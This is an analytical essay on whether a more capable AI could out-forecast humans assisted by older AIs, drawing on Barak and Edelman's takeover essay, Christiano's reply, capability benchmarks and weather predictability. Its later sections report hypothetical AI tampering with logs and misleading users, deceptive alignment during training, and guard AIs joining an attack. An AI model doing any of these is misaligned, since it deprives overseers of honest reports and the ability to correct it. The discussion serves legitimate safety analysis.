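# Could a more capable AI out-predict humans assisted by earlier AI systems?

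## The contest and how prediction is measured

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system gains lasting control over human society against people's wishes. Arguments about takeover often set one very capable AI against humans without AI assistance, and assume that the AI can predict what people will do while they cannot predict what it will do. However, AI companies release new models every few months, and many people use them. The first system capable of attempting a takeover will probably appear in a world where governments, companies and private citizens already have systems almost as good.

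The likelier contest is between a newer AI and a coalition of many humans who work together with the help of older AIs, say last year's. The newer AI is the most capable system in the contest, about one model generation ahead of anything the coalition has. Its edge is the difference in ability between the two sides on some stated measure. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman described a similar contest, between an AI that makes its own long-term plans and humans with AI assistants, and they doubted that the AI's advantage would be insurmountable. The questions are which side would foresee more and whether the difference would settle the outcome.

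This setup favors the coalition by assuming that its members share what they know and that their AIs actually work for them. In a real coalition, either assumption could be false.

### Three kinds of foresight

"Out-predict" can mean three different things, and an AI could be much better at one without being much better at the others.

One kind of prediction is forecasting events that neither side controls, such as an election abroad, a drought, or the price of copper next spring. Both sides face the same question, and predicting the event usually does not change it, though a widely believed forecast of a bank run can cause one. Tournaments can score this ability directly, and Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts recent AI forecasters close to the best humans.

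Anticipating an opponent's moves is a different problem because the opponent reacts. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time leaves nothing to predict, so even the cleverest opponent can only break even on average. Real organisations are rarely so random. Their habits, budgets, published plans and legal obligations help an opponent guess what they will do next. The newer AI may also have an advantage that owes little to intelligence. If the coalition relies on models that anyone can download, the newer AI could rehearse its moves against copies of them, while the coalition has no copy of the newer AI to rehearse against.

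Another ability is predicting the effects of one's own plans. Unlike a forecaster, a planner can discard plans with unclear effects and look for one that works in most of the futures it cannot tell apart. But a plan that runs for years depends on the decisions of thousands of other people, and Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help least with such plans. This ability is also the hardest of these to measure. A forecaster gets a score on each of hundreds of questions, but a planner carries out only one plan, and nobody sees what the rejected ones would have done.

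A takeover attempt would need all of these abilities together. Good evidence exists mainly for forecasting outside events and predicting opponents' moves in games with fixed rules, so any conclusion about long plans must rely on indirect evidence.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. Suppose Ann gives an event a 70% chance and Bob gives it 80%. If it happens, Ann scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and Bob scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it does not, Ann scores 0.49 and Bob scores 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that score is a useful benchmark for a forecaster who knows nothing.

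Bob did better on that one event, but was he the better forecaster? Say the event had a true chance p, given everything that anyone could have known beforehand. A forecaster who states the probability f should then expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when f equals p. The first term is irreducible uncertainty, the part of the outcome that no forecaster could predict from the information available beforehand. Its average over a set of questions is the forecasting ceiling, the best average score any forecaster could reach on that set.

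If p was 70%, Ann's forecast was perfect, and her expected score is 0.21. Bob's is 0.22. Luck easily hides such a small difference, because the event happens seven times in ten, and each time it does, the overconfident Bob gets the better score. Ann and Bob would have to answer more than 300 independent questions of this kind before her expected lead reached two standard errors. A contest for control of a country, or of the world, might depend on a dozen big uncertain events, and a real edge in forecasting might not show over so few.

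How much of the uncertainty is irreducible varies widely by subject. Astral Codex Ten suggests that almost none of it is for the question of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because someone who truly understood both AI and economics might know nearly all there is to know about it. For a match between two even teams, almost all of the uncertainty is irreducible. Nobody has measured the limit on predictive accuracy for the questions that would decide a takeover.

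A forecaster can be well calibrated without having a low Brier score. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose half of 100 questions come true. A forecaster who says 50% for every question is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Another forecaster says 90% for half of the questions and 10% for the rest, and nine in ten of those calls go the expected way. She is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09 because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Extra intelligence would have to improve that ability.

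The coalition has a statistical advantage over a lone forecaster because it can make an aggregate forecast, a single probability that combines the forecasts of many people or systems. If two members forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while the midpoint of their forecasts, 70%, scores a slightly better 0.09. Because the score squares the error, the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them. Averaging only cancels errors that differ, so a thousand people who all consult the same older AI may amount to few independent opinions.

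### How big is a year's lead?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has scored between 166 and 169 in different editions of the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI's dated list of scores shows that the record had risen from 150 to 153 in November 2025. The best system of late 2026 therefore scores somewhat more than 20 points above the best of a year earlier. That gain is unusually large, since the trend after September 2024 was 14 points a year, and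 Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point.

Is 14 points a lot? It depends on what one asks the systems to do. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links the index to a benchmark score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A lead of L points multiplies the odds of success (the score divided by one minus the score) by e^(αL). Epoch's examples include WeirdML, with a shallow slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steep slope of 0.21. At slopes like these, a 14-point lead has the following effects.

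| Older AI's score | Newer AI's score, shallow slope (0.08) | Newer AI's score, steep slope (0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.7% |

A year of AI progress can turn near-certain failure into an even chance of success on one task, while adding only three points to an already high score on another. Judging whether a newer AI would beat last year's therefore requires knowing how hard the task is and how sharply the success rate rises with ability.

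METR, an organisation that tests how capable and dangerous AI systems are, uses a more tangible scale, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. When Epoch AI launched its index, it noted that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of this horizon, so 14 points would mean nearly three doublings, or tasks about seven times as long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, and by May METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long. Epoch AI studies the trend in the horizon's logarithm, because that grows roughly in a straight line, while the horizon in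 hours rises ever more steeply.

The gap between two models can vary just as much from test to test. Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5.2 compares it with its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, the score rose from 83.5% to 89.3%. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, it rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. Depending on the test, one could use Anthropic's numbers to describe the newer model as slightly better or more than twice as good.

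The most capable system overall is not the most capable at everything. GPT-6 Astra led the whole index and its mathematics portion in September, but it trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The overall order is also uncertain near the top. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Some of these results depend on statistical choices, and Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the treatment of perfect scores affects them. A high index score does not guarantee competence at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at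 the top of its index.

None of these scales measures foresight directly, so a lead of 14 or 20 points cannot simply stand in for an edge in prediction.

A year is also a long lead by current standards. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by much less. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 on Epoch AI's index in July 2026, about what OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored in March, a lag of roughly four months. The true lag may be longer, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the benchmarks. Customers who pay for access to closed models can get closer still. On a different index, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher than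 both, and only Fable 5.2 scored higher than that. The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly. Within eleven weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched it on that index at about 15% of the cost per task. A coalition a few months behind might therefore be able to run several copies of its AI for what one cost at launch.

The gap widens again because companies use their models internally before they sell them. The AI commentator thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic already had a successor in internal use when it released its latest model. If the newer AI in the contest is unreleased, the public's systems are at least one step behind it, whatever the published rankings show.

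### Better and decisively better

If the newer AI predicts better than the coalition, its predictions are more accurate on average over many questions. Whether it wins depends on how predictive accuracy affects the contest's outcome.

In a toy example, the newer AI's foresight gives it a 52% chance of winning each round of a contest, and the rounds are independent. In a single round, this edge hardly matters. Over 101 rounds, the newer AI wins the majority about 66% of the time, and over 1,001 rounds, about 90%. But even then it finishes only 40 wins ahead on average, so a coalition that starts with the equivalent of a 50-win lead (more people, more money, more computers, physical control of the power stations) is still the favourite.

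Being close to perfect prediction does not by itself make the coalition safe. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of chess players who are 99% of the way to perfect play against machines that are 99.9% of the way. The machines might still win every game, because a long game gives the players many chances to err and the machines usually exploit those errors. The coalition's safety therefore depends on whether errors accumulate, as they do in chess, or whether a side can recover from a mistake.

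The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Better prediction doesn't guarantee such a lead, since an AI could win every forecasting tournament it entered and still have no way to make a government obey it. A side might also get the lead without forecasting better than its opponents, for example by having a weapon that nobody can defend against. Anyone who argues that better prediction would lead to takeover therefore has to show that the AI's edge extends to opponents' moves and to its own long plans, that it outweighs whatever the coalition has more of, and that it lasts long enough to use. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a side whose plan needs a thousand small wins may have to win most of them against opponents whose AIs have caught up with the one that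 made the plan.

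## Two rival firms, one led by humans and one by an AI

In November 2022, Barak and Edelman proposed a thought experiment to ask whether an AI could take over a world in which its opponents also have AIs. Two companies compete in the same market. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisors, and an AI runs every part of the other. Barak and Edelman expected an AI engineer to beat an unaided human engineer easily, but they expected a much smaller gap, and perhaps none, between the two chief executives.

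Their essay classifies AI systems by how far ahead their goals lie. A short-term AI has goals that people can check soon, such as writing a program that passes certain tests, designing a cheap bridge that carries the required traffic, or choosing stocks for next week. A long-term AI pursues its own plans over years. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, and nobody can confidently judge a strategy for it until someone has tried it. Barak and Edelman define a system as having a goal if that goal is the simplest explanation of what the system has done, so having a goal doesn't imply having feelings.

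The division isn't exact. One reader objected that science also depends on long plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces, and nobody could be sure the outline was useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

In the human-led firm, an AI advisor can simulate the effects of decisions and recommend one, but it has to justify its advice by a result that people can measure. For example, it could recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI executive's strategy might instead resemble a queen sacrifice in chess that works because the player has a good answer to every sequence of replies. The full justification would be a tree of moves too large for anyone to read. The firm would profit only if it followed the strategy to the end, so its board would have to trust the AI blindly.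 Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would do this. They also see little evidence that such strategies would work in business, where chance and other people's decisions disrupt elaborate plans.

One commenter asked how easily a human with an AI advisor becomes an appendage of the AI. Barak answered that chief executives usually aren't the smartest people in their companies, yet they aren't appendages of their engineers. His answer works as long as the executive can tell good advice from bad. If she can't and therefore approves everything, an AI leads both firms, and the supposedly human-led firm is led by the older AI.

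### The claim that carries the argument

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI could far outperform every human in many fields. They argue that humans would lose control to such an AI only if both of these hypotheses were true:

- **Hypothesis 1:** There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
- **Hypothesis 2:** In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

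Hypothesis 1 is not enough for a takeover, because the AI would have to defeat people equipped with all the AI tools they have by then. If short-term AIs are about as useful as long-term ones in business, research and war, a country can use only short-term AIs and lose little. Hypothesis 2 implies that a country that did so would fall far behind, so the essay's reassuring conclusion depends on hypothesis 2 being false.

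Barak and Edelman think people can build short-term AIs just as powerful as the long-term one, but the coalition's AIs are a generation old. The newer AI might therefore be better at short-term work even if long-term planning gives it no advantage. A commenter suggested that an AI with no special talent for long plans would make short plans where it did have an advantage, such as using superior engineering skills to break into computer networks. The essay's argument doesn't rule this out, and whether such an attack would succeed depends on how well last year's AIs can defend a network against this year's.

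Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, replied in detail to Barak and Edelman's essay on the forum LessWrong and agreed with much of it. He thought AI systems would tend to have a comparative advantage in short, well-defined decisions, and he shared their doubts about an AI outwitting humanity with intricate plots. He also thought AI would probably not take over the world, but he put the risk at 10–20% and did not find that comforting.

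Christiano disagreed mainly about hypothesis 2. Barak and Edelman consider that it could be true if long-term planning proves so useful that people build AIs to do it. Christiano replied that training might produce long-term goals that nobody asked for. If that happened to all of the most capable systems, hypothesis 2 would be true even if they planned no better than humans.

### Does intelligence help less with longer plans?

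Barak and Edelman's first reason for doubting hypothesis 2 is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. Over a short horizon, a sophisticated forecaster can do far better than a simple rule. Over a longer one, small unknowns grow and many other people make their own choices, so her errors rise until her best forecast is no better than the simple rule's, as happens with weather forecasts. Beyond that point, extra intelligence doesn't help. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock similarly advises would-be superforecasters to skip the questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those that nobody can, and to work on the ones in between.

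They also see diminishing returns in persuasion, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. A commenter answered that a human is clearly better at this than another dog, because the human can distract the dog or offer it something it prefers. The reply is fair, and it bears on how well an AI could predict its opponents, because a persuader needs to know what the other side wants. That may be much easier to predict than the state of the world in ten years.

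Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, thought the essay misapplied chaos theory. In a chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds, today's measurements eventually become useless for predicting the distant future. She argued that economies and technologies have no such bounds on any scale that matters here. Growth has continued for a very long time without settling down, so a planner who gathers resources and develops technology can still affect the distant future.

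Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures well, and a chaotic part, which amounts to noise in the long run. He added that more complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, and pointed to theorems in the analysis of Boolean functions, which are rules that turn many yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer.

A small calculation shows what he meant. Suppose a decision depends on 21 yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true, and the planner is right about each with probability 95%. If the correct decision is whatever the majority of the facts favour, she gets it right about 86% of the time. If it depends on whether the number of true facts is odd or even, a single mistake reverses the answer, and her success rate is

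(1 + 0.9²¹) / 2 ≈ 55%

which is barely better than a coin toss. However, if a rival is right about each fact 99% of the time, he gets the odd-or-even decision right 83% of the time. Intricate plans favour the side with better information, and a newer AI that had only better reasoning might gain little from them. An AI that had also read its opponents' messages might gain a lot.

Kosoy wasn't persuaded. She argued that processes run on many timescales, and a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what to do today. Her point and Barak's are partly compatible. If whoever has the most money, computers and allies will do best in the slow, predictable part of the future, the coalition can see that as well as the newer AI can. The contest then depends on which side is better at acquiring those resources, and much of that is short-term work.

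A reader of the essay raised a harder problem for the coalition. A single working plan would be enough to show that an AI could win by intricate planning, so showing that it couldn't requires ruling out every such plan. Barak and Edelman's arguments are too general to do that. They present their claims as more likely true than false, which leaves room for an exception.

### The scores of Swedish executives

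Barak and Edelman argue that if information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation measures spread, and roughly one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above the average.) Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues studied Swedish politicians in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), using unusually rich data on the whole population. Barak and Edelman took from this study the average scores of Swedish men in several occupations on the army's entrance tests. The scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

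| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
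| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Executives of the largest firms earned three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman conclude that jobs with longer horizons demand less of the ability that AI is likely to have in abundance. They find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer executives, given how much executives are paid.

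The contrast with doctors is less certain than the table suggests. *Chief Executives* (2014), a blog post about another study of Swedish conscripts, puts both executives of large companies and doctors about one standard deviation above average in cognitive ability. Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful* puts the median large-company executive in the top 17%, which is about the same level. The sources agree that executives are clever but not exceptional, though they disagree on whether doctors are cleverer.

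Christiano thought he could learn almost nothing about planning from the executive data, and he called the argument based on it the weakest part of the essay. He wrote that competent executives are quite smart, and that cognitive abilities are only modestly correlated, so one test can miss those that matter. He added that experience also contributes a great deal and that companies don't always choose the best candidate. If anything, he took executives' high pay and above-average intelligence as some evidence that intelligence affects how well their firms do.

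Another commenter pointed out that if leadership depends on several traits, choosing people for all of them lowers their average on any one. Suppose that performance is the sum of ten independent and equally important traits, one of them intelligence, and that companies appoint the best 0.1% of people. The average executive is then about 3.4 standard deviations above average in overall performance, but only about 1.1 above average in each trait. The executives' intelligence scores look much like the Swedish ones, even though extra intelligence has no diminishing returns in this example. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether intelligence stops mattering or is simply one of many things that matter.

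Pay gives a more direct test. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) compared the pay of Swedish executives with their cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height at age 18. Pay rose almost linearly with these traits, with little sign of a plateau, but the traits correlated only weakly with pay and firm size. The median executive of a large company was in the top 5% for the three traits combined, and differed from people in other skilled professions mostly in noncognitive ability. In a 2014 version of the paper, they attributed less than a quarter of executives' extra pay to the measured traits. Pay is an imperfect measure of strategic skill, and tests taken at 18 don't measure what executives learned later.

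Edelman accepted that the executive data might be the essay's weakest point. The essay was closer to Barak's views than to his, and he said the lack of good evidence on intelligence and long-term strategy was a major reason for his own uncertainty. He also said that even if greater intelligence made executives better, short-term AIs might give human executives all of that improvement. In the contest with a newer AI, the coalition's older AIs would have to provide it. They could make up for much of what an unaided human lacks, and the newer side's remaining advantage would then be the gap between the two generations of AI.

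None of these studies includes anyone far outside the human range. Barak conceded that an AI with the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000 might have abilities that the difference between 120 and 140 doesn't reveal, though he saw no evidence for such a jump. He opened a May 2023 post on his blog, Windows on Theory, by noting that intelligence has no agreed definition. The same problem affects any attempt to infer an AI's strategic ability from people's test scores.

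### Could people borrow the long-term AI's skills?

Barak and Edelman suggest that even if long-term AIs did turn out to be better strategists, people might still extract the useful parts without the long-term goals. Researchers have identified and reused components inside neural networks. Ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, also helped improve Stockfish, a chess program that uses no reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful actions).

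Christiano didn't find Stockfish a convincing example, and he couldn't see how anyone would extract short-term parts from a long-term system, even in principle. Edelman agreed that this would probably be extremely hard. Barak called it an open question but thought the opposite problem might matter more. Companies would probably begin with short-term systems and would have to keep them from acquiring long-term goals.

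The essay also suggests that the coalition could have an easier task, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it. An AI could explain its reasoning to people who would never have thought of it themselves. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, although humanity took thousands of years to discover it. But this would help least with the AI executive's chess-like strategy, which Barak and Edelman themselves say may have no short explanation. The coalition could safely copy any strategy it could check, but would have to guess about the others.

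Barak and Edelman think the newer AI would be slow to widen its lead by improving itself, because there are limits on what a given amount of computing power and data can achieve. Christiano also doubted that an AI could improve itself rapidly without limit, but he expected research to keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Edelman replied that, in the results he had seen, better designs mostly had the same effect as a fixed multiple of computing power. If so, a coalition with enough extra computers could offset a better design. Christiano found this consistent with his own view but thought the reductions could be large. As a conservative guess, he suggested that doubling the research effort could cut the required computing power to a quarter, which would allow explosive growth until the returns to research diminished much faster. If designs kept improving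 at that rate, the coalition would need ever more computers to keep up.

### Learning from results that take years

Barak and Edelman also doubt that companies can easily train long-term planners. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and learns from the rewards. Suppose that the reward comes only after H steps and that each step carries a risk q of running into a dead end. An attempt then reaches the reward with probability

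(1 − q)^H

If the risk of failure is 1% per step, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 4 in 100,000 get through 1,000. The useful training signal therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. AlphaZero could still learn because chess allows few moves in each position and a program can return to the same position to try a different move. No company can rerun the past ten years to see how a different strategy would have turned out.

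In the discussion, Barak roughly estimated that a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would need about 100 billion updates, each requiring a result to learn from. He thought this made the current way of building AI almost incompatible with long-term goals. Christiano agreed that slow feedback would make AIs worse at complex skills that people can judge only after a long time, but he did not consider it a strong argument against AIs having long-term goals. He argued that language models learn a good deal about how the world changes over longer periods, even though they train by predicting the next word. He also thought that most planning consists of short mental steps applied to a distant question, and that a system could practise those steps without waiting years for a result.

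Sam Marks, another commenter, gave the example of a company that trains an AI to imitate long-term plans written by human experts. The AI would get immediate feedback on every word and learn to write plans about as good as theirs. By itself, this method would give the AI little edge over a coalition that includes those experts.

Some of the essay's assumptions about training look dated in 2026. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. AI companies now routinely use it to train language models, though mostly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. This supports the essay's prediction that powerful systems would learn from short-term objectives, but gives less support to the idea that such training would leave them unable to carry out long tasks.

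The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pressed Barak on this point, asking whether he was predicting that AIs in 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods in varied environments, and offered to bet on it. Barak's forecast was more modest: an AI that worked alone for a long time would do so in pieces, each making progress that people could understand. For example, a self-driving car would cross the United States by driving from one point to the next, and nobody would train it by rewarding only the arrivals in Los Angeles. Kokotajlo expected at least some training on final results and doubted that people would find the systems easy to interpret.

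After METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a bet against long autonomous work would have looked poor. But the essay is about work that lasts years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven more doublings. At the index's trend of nearly three doublings a year, the time horizon would reach a working year in about two and a half years, and even then the model would finish only about half of such tasks. METR's tasks also don't include thousands of people who change their plans in response.

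### Goals that nobody asked for

Barak and Edelman argue that short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the goal is connected with what the training rewards. They imagine an AI programmer that is rewarded whenever its code passes tests. Once deployed, it also writes the tests for its future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low reward now, and collect easy rewards later. They think it wouldn't, because its training maximised the reward for each task separately. Their real example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could have made its text highly predictable by repeating the word "blah", since after ten repetitions another is very likely. But the first few repetitions would have scored badly, and GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction of human text separately.

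Christiano described two ways in which long-term goals might appear anyway. One begins with a company that wants good software. It learns more about the code the AI writes by running it and watching what users report in the first hour than by reading it. But this feedback also rewards code that hides problems, tampers with logs or misleads users. When the company discovers the tampering weeks later, it can add those cases to the training as examples of what not to do. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company will eventually notice. The second lesson requires it to care about what happens long after the task is over. Christiano's wild guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if companies kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

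Edelman objected that businesses would have to ignore a danger that was costing them money. He compared a tampering AI to a dishonest employee or careless accounting, which companies take serious steps to avoid. He also doubted that AIs could hide their tampering so well that no damage came to light. Christiano expected the damage to show, but he worried that retraining would cheaply remove the visible problem, and that companies that settled for this would outcompete those that looked for the cause.

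The other route is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect a different goal. Suppose a system has acquired some long-term goal by chance. If it does badly in training, the training will change it and it will no longer pursue that goal, so it does well. Many different long-term goals would lead to the same good performance, so watching the system's behaviour in training wouldn't reveal which one it had. Christiano gave about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and resist simple fixes.

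Edelman considered the idea speculative but plausible. He suggested that if a system kept its goal in a separate part, developers might be able to push that part towards short-term goals. A system with the right short-term goal might also learn faster, because it could improve over many training episodes. A deceptive system would have to work out within each episode how to perform well. Most importantly, he argued that deceptive alignment would have to happen extremely consistently for hypothesis 2 to be true. If it happened only sometimes, people would still have powerful AIs without long-term goals.

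Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much less dangerous, but people might be unable to tell the deceptive systems from the others. A coalition of millions of systems may also use only a handful of models, so consistent deception might require the same failure in only a few training runs. If those models come from the company that built the newer AI and were trained with the same methods, they may have the same faults.

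### Would the coalition's AIs stay loyal?

The same possibility casts doubt on whether the contest would be between humans with AIs and an AI alone. Barak and Edelman want people to rely more on preventing and deterring attacks, with short-term AIs helping to secure their systems and watch other AIs. Christiano thought they greatly underestimated the difficulty. If AIs far surpass humans at short tasks, humans will depend on some AIs to contain the others. If misaligned goals are widespread, the AIs guarding people might join the attack.

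Edelman asked whether this assumed that the guards had long-term goals of their own, and Christiano said it did. If all of the most effective AIs had such goals and could achieve them by acting together, the relevant contest would be between those AIs and everyone else. Greater numbers would no longer favour the coalition, because most of its strength would be on the other side.

Barak proposed to limit the danger by dividing the work. In a software company, separate AIs might write code, look for bugs in it, propose features and evaluate the results. Each would have its own narrow objective, and managers would accept a change only if it improved something they could measure, such as the speed of a website. Christiano liked the approach but doubted how much it would help. He compared the managers to people who know nothing about software overseeing the senior engineers who build Amazon, each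 of whom cares only about looking good that day. The engineers can criticise one another's work, but the managers still have to decide whom to believe.

The leading models of 2026 are generalists, and a company can use copies of one model as programmer, tester and advisor. The copies may share the same faults even when their instructions differ. A coalition that wants independent checks therefore has a reason to use models from several developers, even if some of those models are weaker.

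Barak conceded that deterrence was a serious problem but still hoped prevention could work, since AI would help people secure computers as well as attack them. Christiano thought defenders might plausibly win in computer security even against a much more capable attacker, but he worried about other targets that are harder to protect. Either way, he expected people to need AIs roughly as capable as the dangerous ones and free of harmful long-term goals. Last year's models might be capable enough, but they aren't trustworthy just because they're older.

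## Weather, sport and film revenue: how much better could any forecaster be?

When the newer AI forecasts events that neither side controls, its largest possible lead over the coalition is the gap between the coalition's score and the forecasting ceiling. Suppose the coalition's Brier score on some set of questions is 0.12. A perfect forecaster would improve on that by only 0.01 if the ceiling is 0.11, but by 0.10 if the ceiling is 0.02. Small differences in score can reflect large differences in the forecasts. A forecaster who scores 0.01 worse than the ceiling typically misses the true chance by 10 percentage points (0.1² = 0.01), and one who scores 0.10 worse misses it by about 32 points.

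Barak and Edelman argued that at long horizons a skilled forecaster does no better than a simple rule. In a sketch in their essay, they suggested that before that point, the best possible forecast takes more and more skill, data and computing power as the horizon lengthens. If the sketch is right, extra ability matters most at horizons just short of the point where the simple rule does equally well. Researchers have looked hardest for that point in weather forecasting.

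### The two-week limit

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. Meteorologists never know the exact state of the atmosphere, so every forecast begins with some error e₀. If errors double every d days, the error after t days is

e₀ × 2^(t/d)

The forecast becomes useless once its error is as large as the ordinary variation in the weather, E. That happens after

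d × log₂(E / e₀)

days. Say errors double every two days and the starting error is a hundredth of E. The forecast then lasts about 13 days. Measurements ten times as precise would add a little under 7 days, and another tenfold improvement would add the same again. Precision gets expensive, but this formula sets no final limit.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Errors in small features such as gusts and clouds grow faster than errors in whole storm systems, so removing errors at smaller and smaller scales extends the forecast by less and less. If the first halving of the error gained four days, the next two days, the next one day, and so on, no amount of precision could gain more than eight days.

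Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks. Lorenz later acknowledged that his model lacked processes that matter in real weather, but models that include them have raised the limit only modestly. By one estimate, cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would make forecasts for the middle latitudes useful for about 15 days. In other simulations, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

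### Thirty-day forecasts, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, describes it as one of the leading AI weather models. GraphCast learned from decades of reconstructed past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in as input.

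The researchers ran GraphCast from a recorded starting state and compared its forecast with the actual weather. They calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, changed the numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. After repeating this up to 100 times on a two-day forecast, they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued.

They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020. The corrected starting states cut the squared error of ten-day forecasts by 86% on average, and by at least 77% every time. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the method to 32 days. Those forecasts were about as accurate after 15 days as ordinary ones were after 5. They stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, and had detectable skill at 33. The corrections were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so a somewhat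 better estimate might conceivably have included them.

But no forecaster could have made these corrections at the time, because the method requires data on how the weather turned out. A forecaster might still apply the average correction for the year, but adding it to ordinary starting states reduced the error by only 1–2%. Most of the rest of each correction was specific to the day, and the corrections for temperature and wind bore little resemblance to those from a day or two earlier.

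Another AI weather model, Pangu-Weather, gained much less from the same corrections. They reduced the error in four-day forecasts by 62% for GraphCast and 21% for Pangu-Weather, and they made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. Pangu-Weather can't use all of the corrected data, which probably explains some of the difference. But some of the corrections probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults rather than for errors in the weather data.

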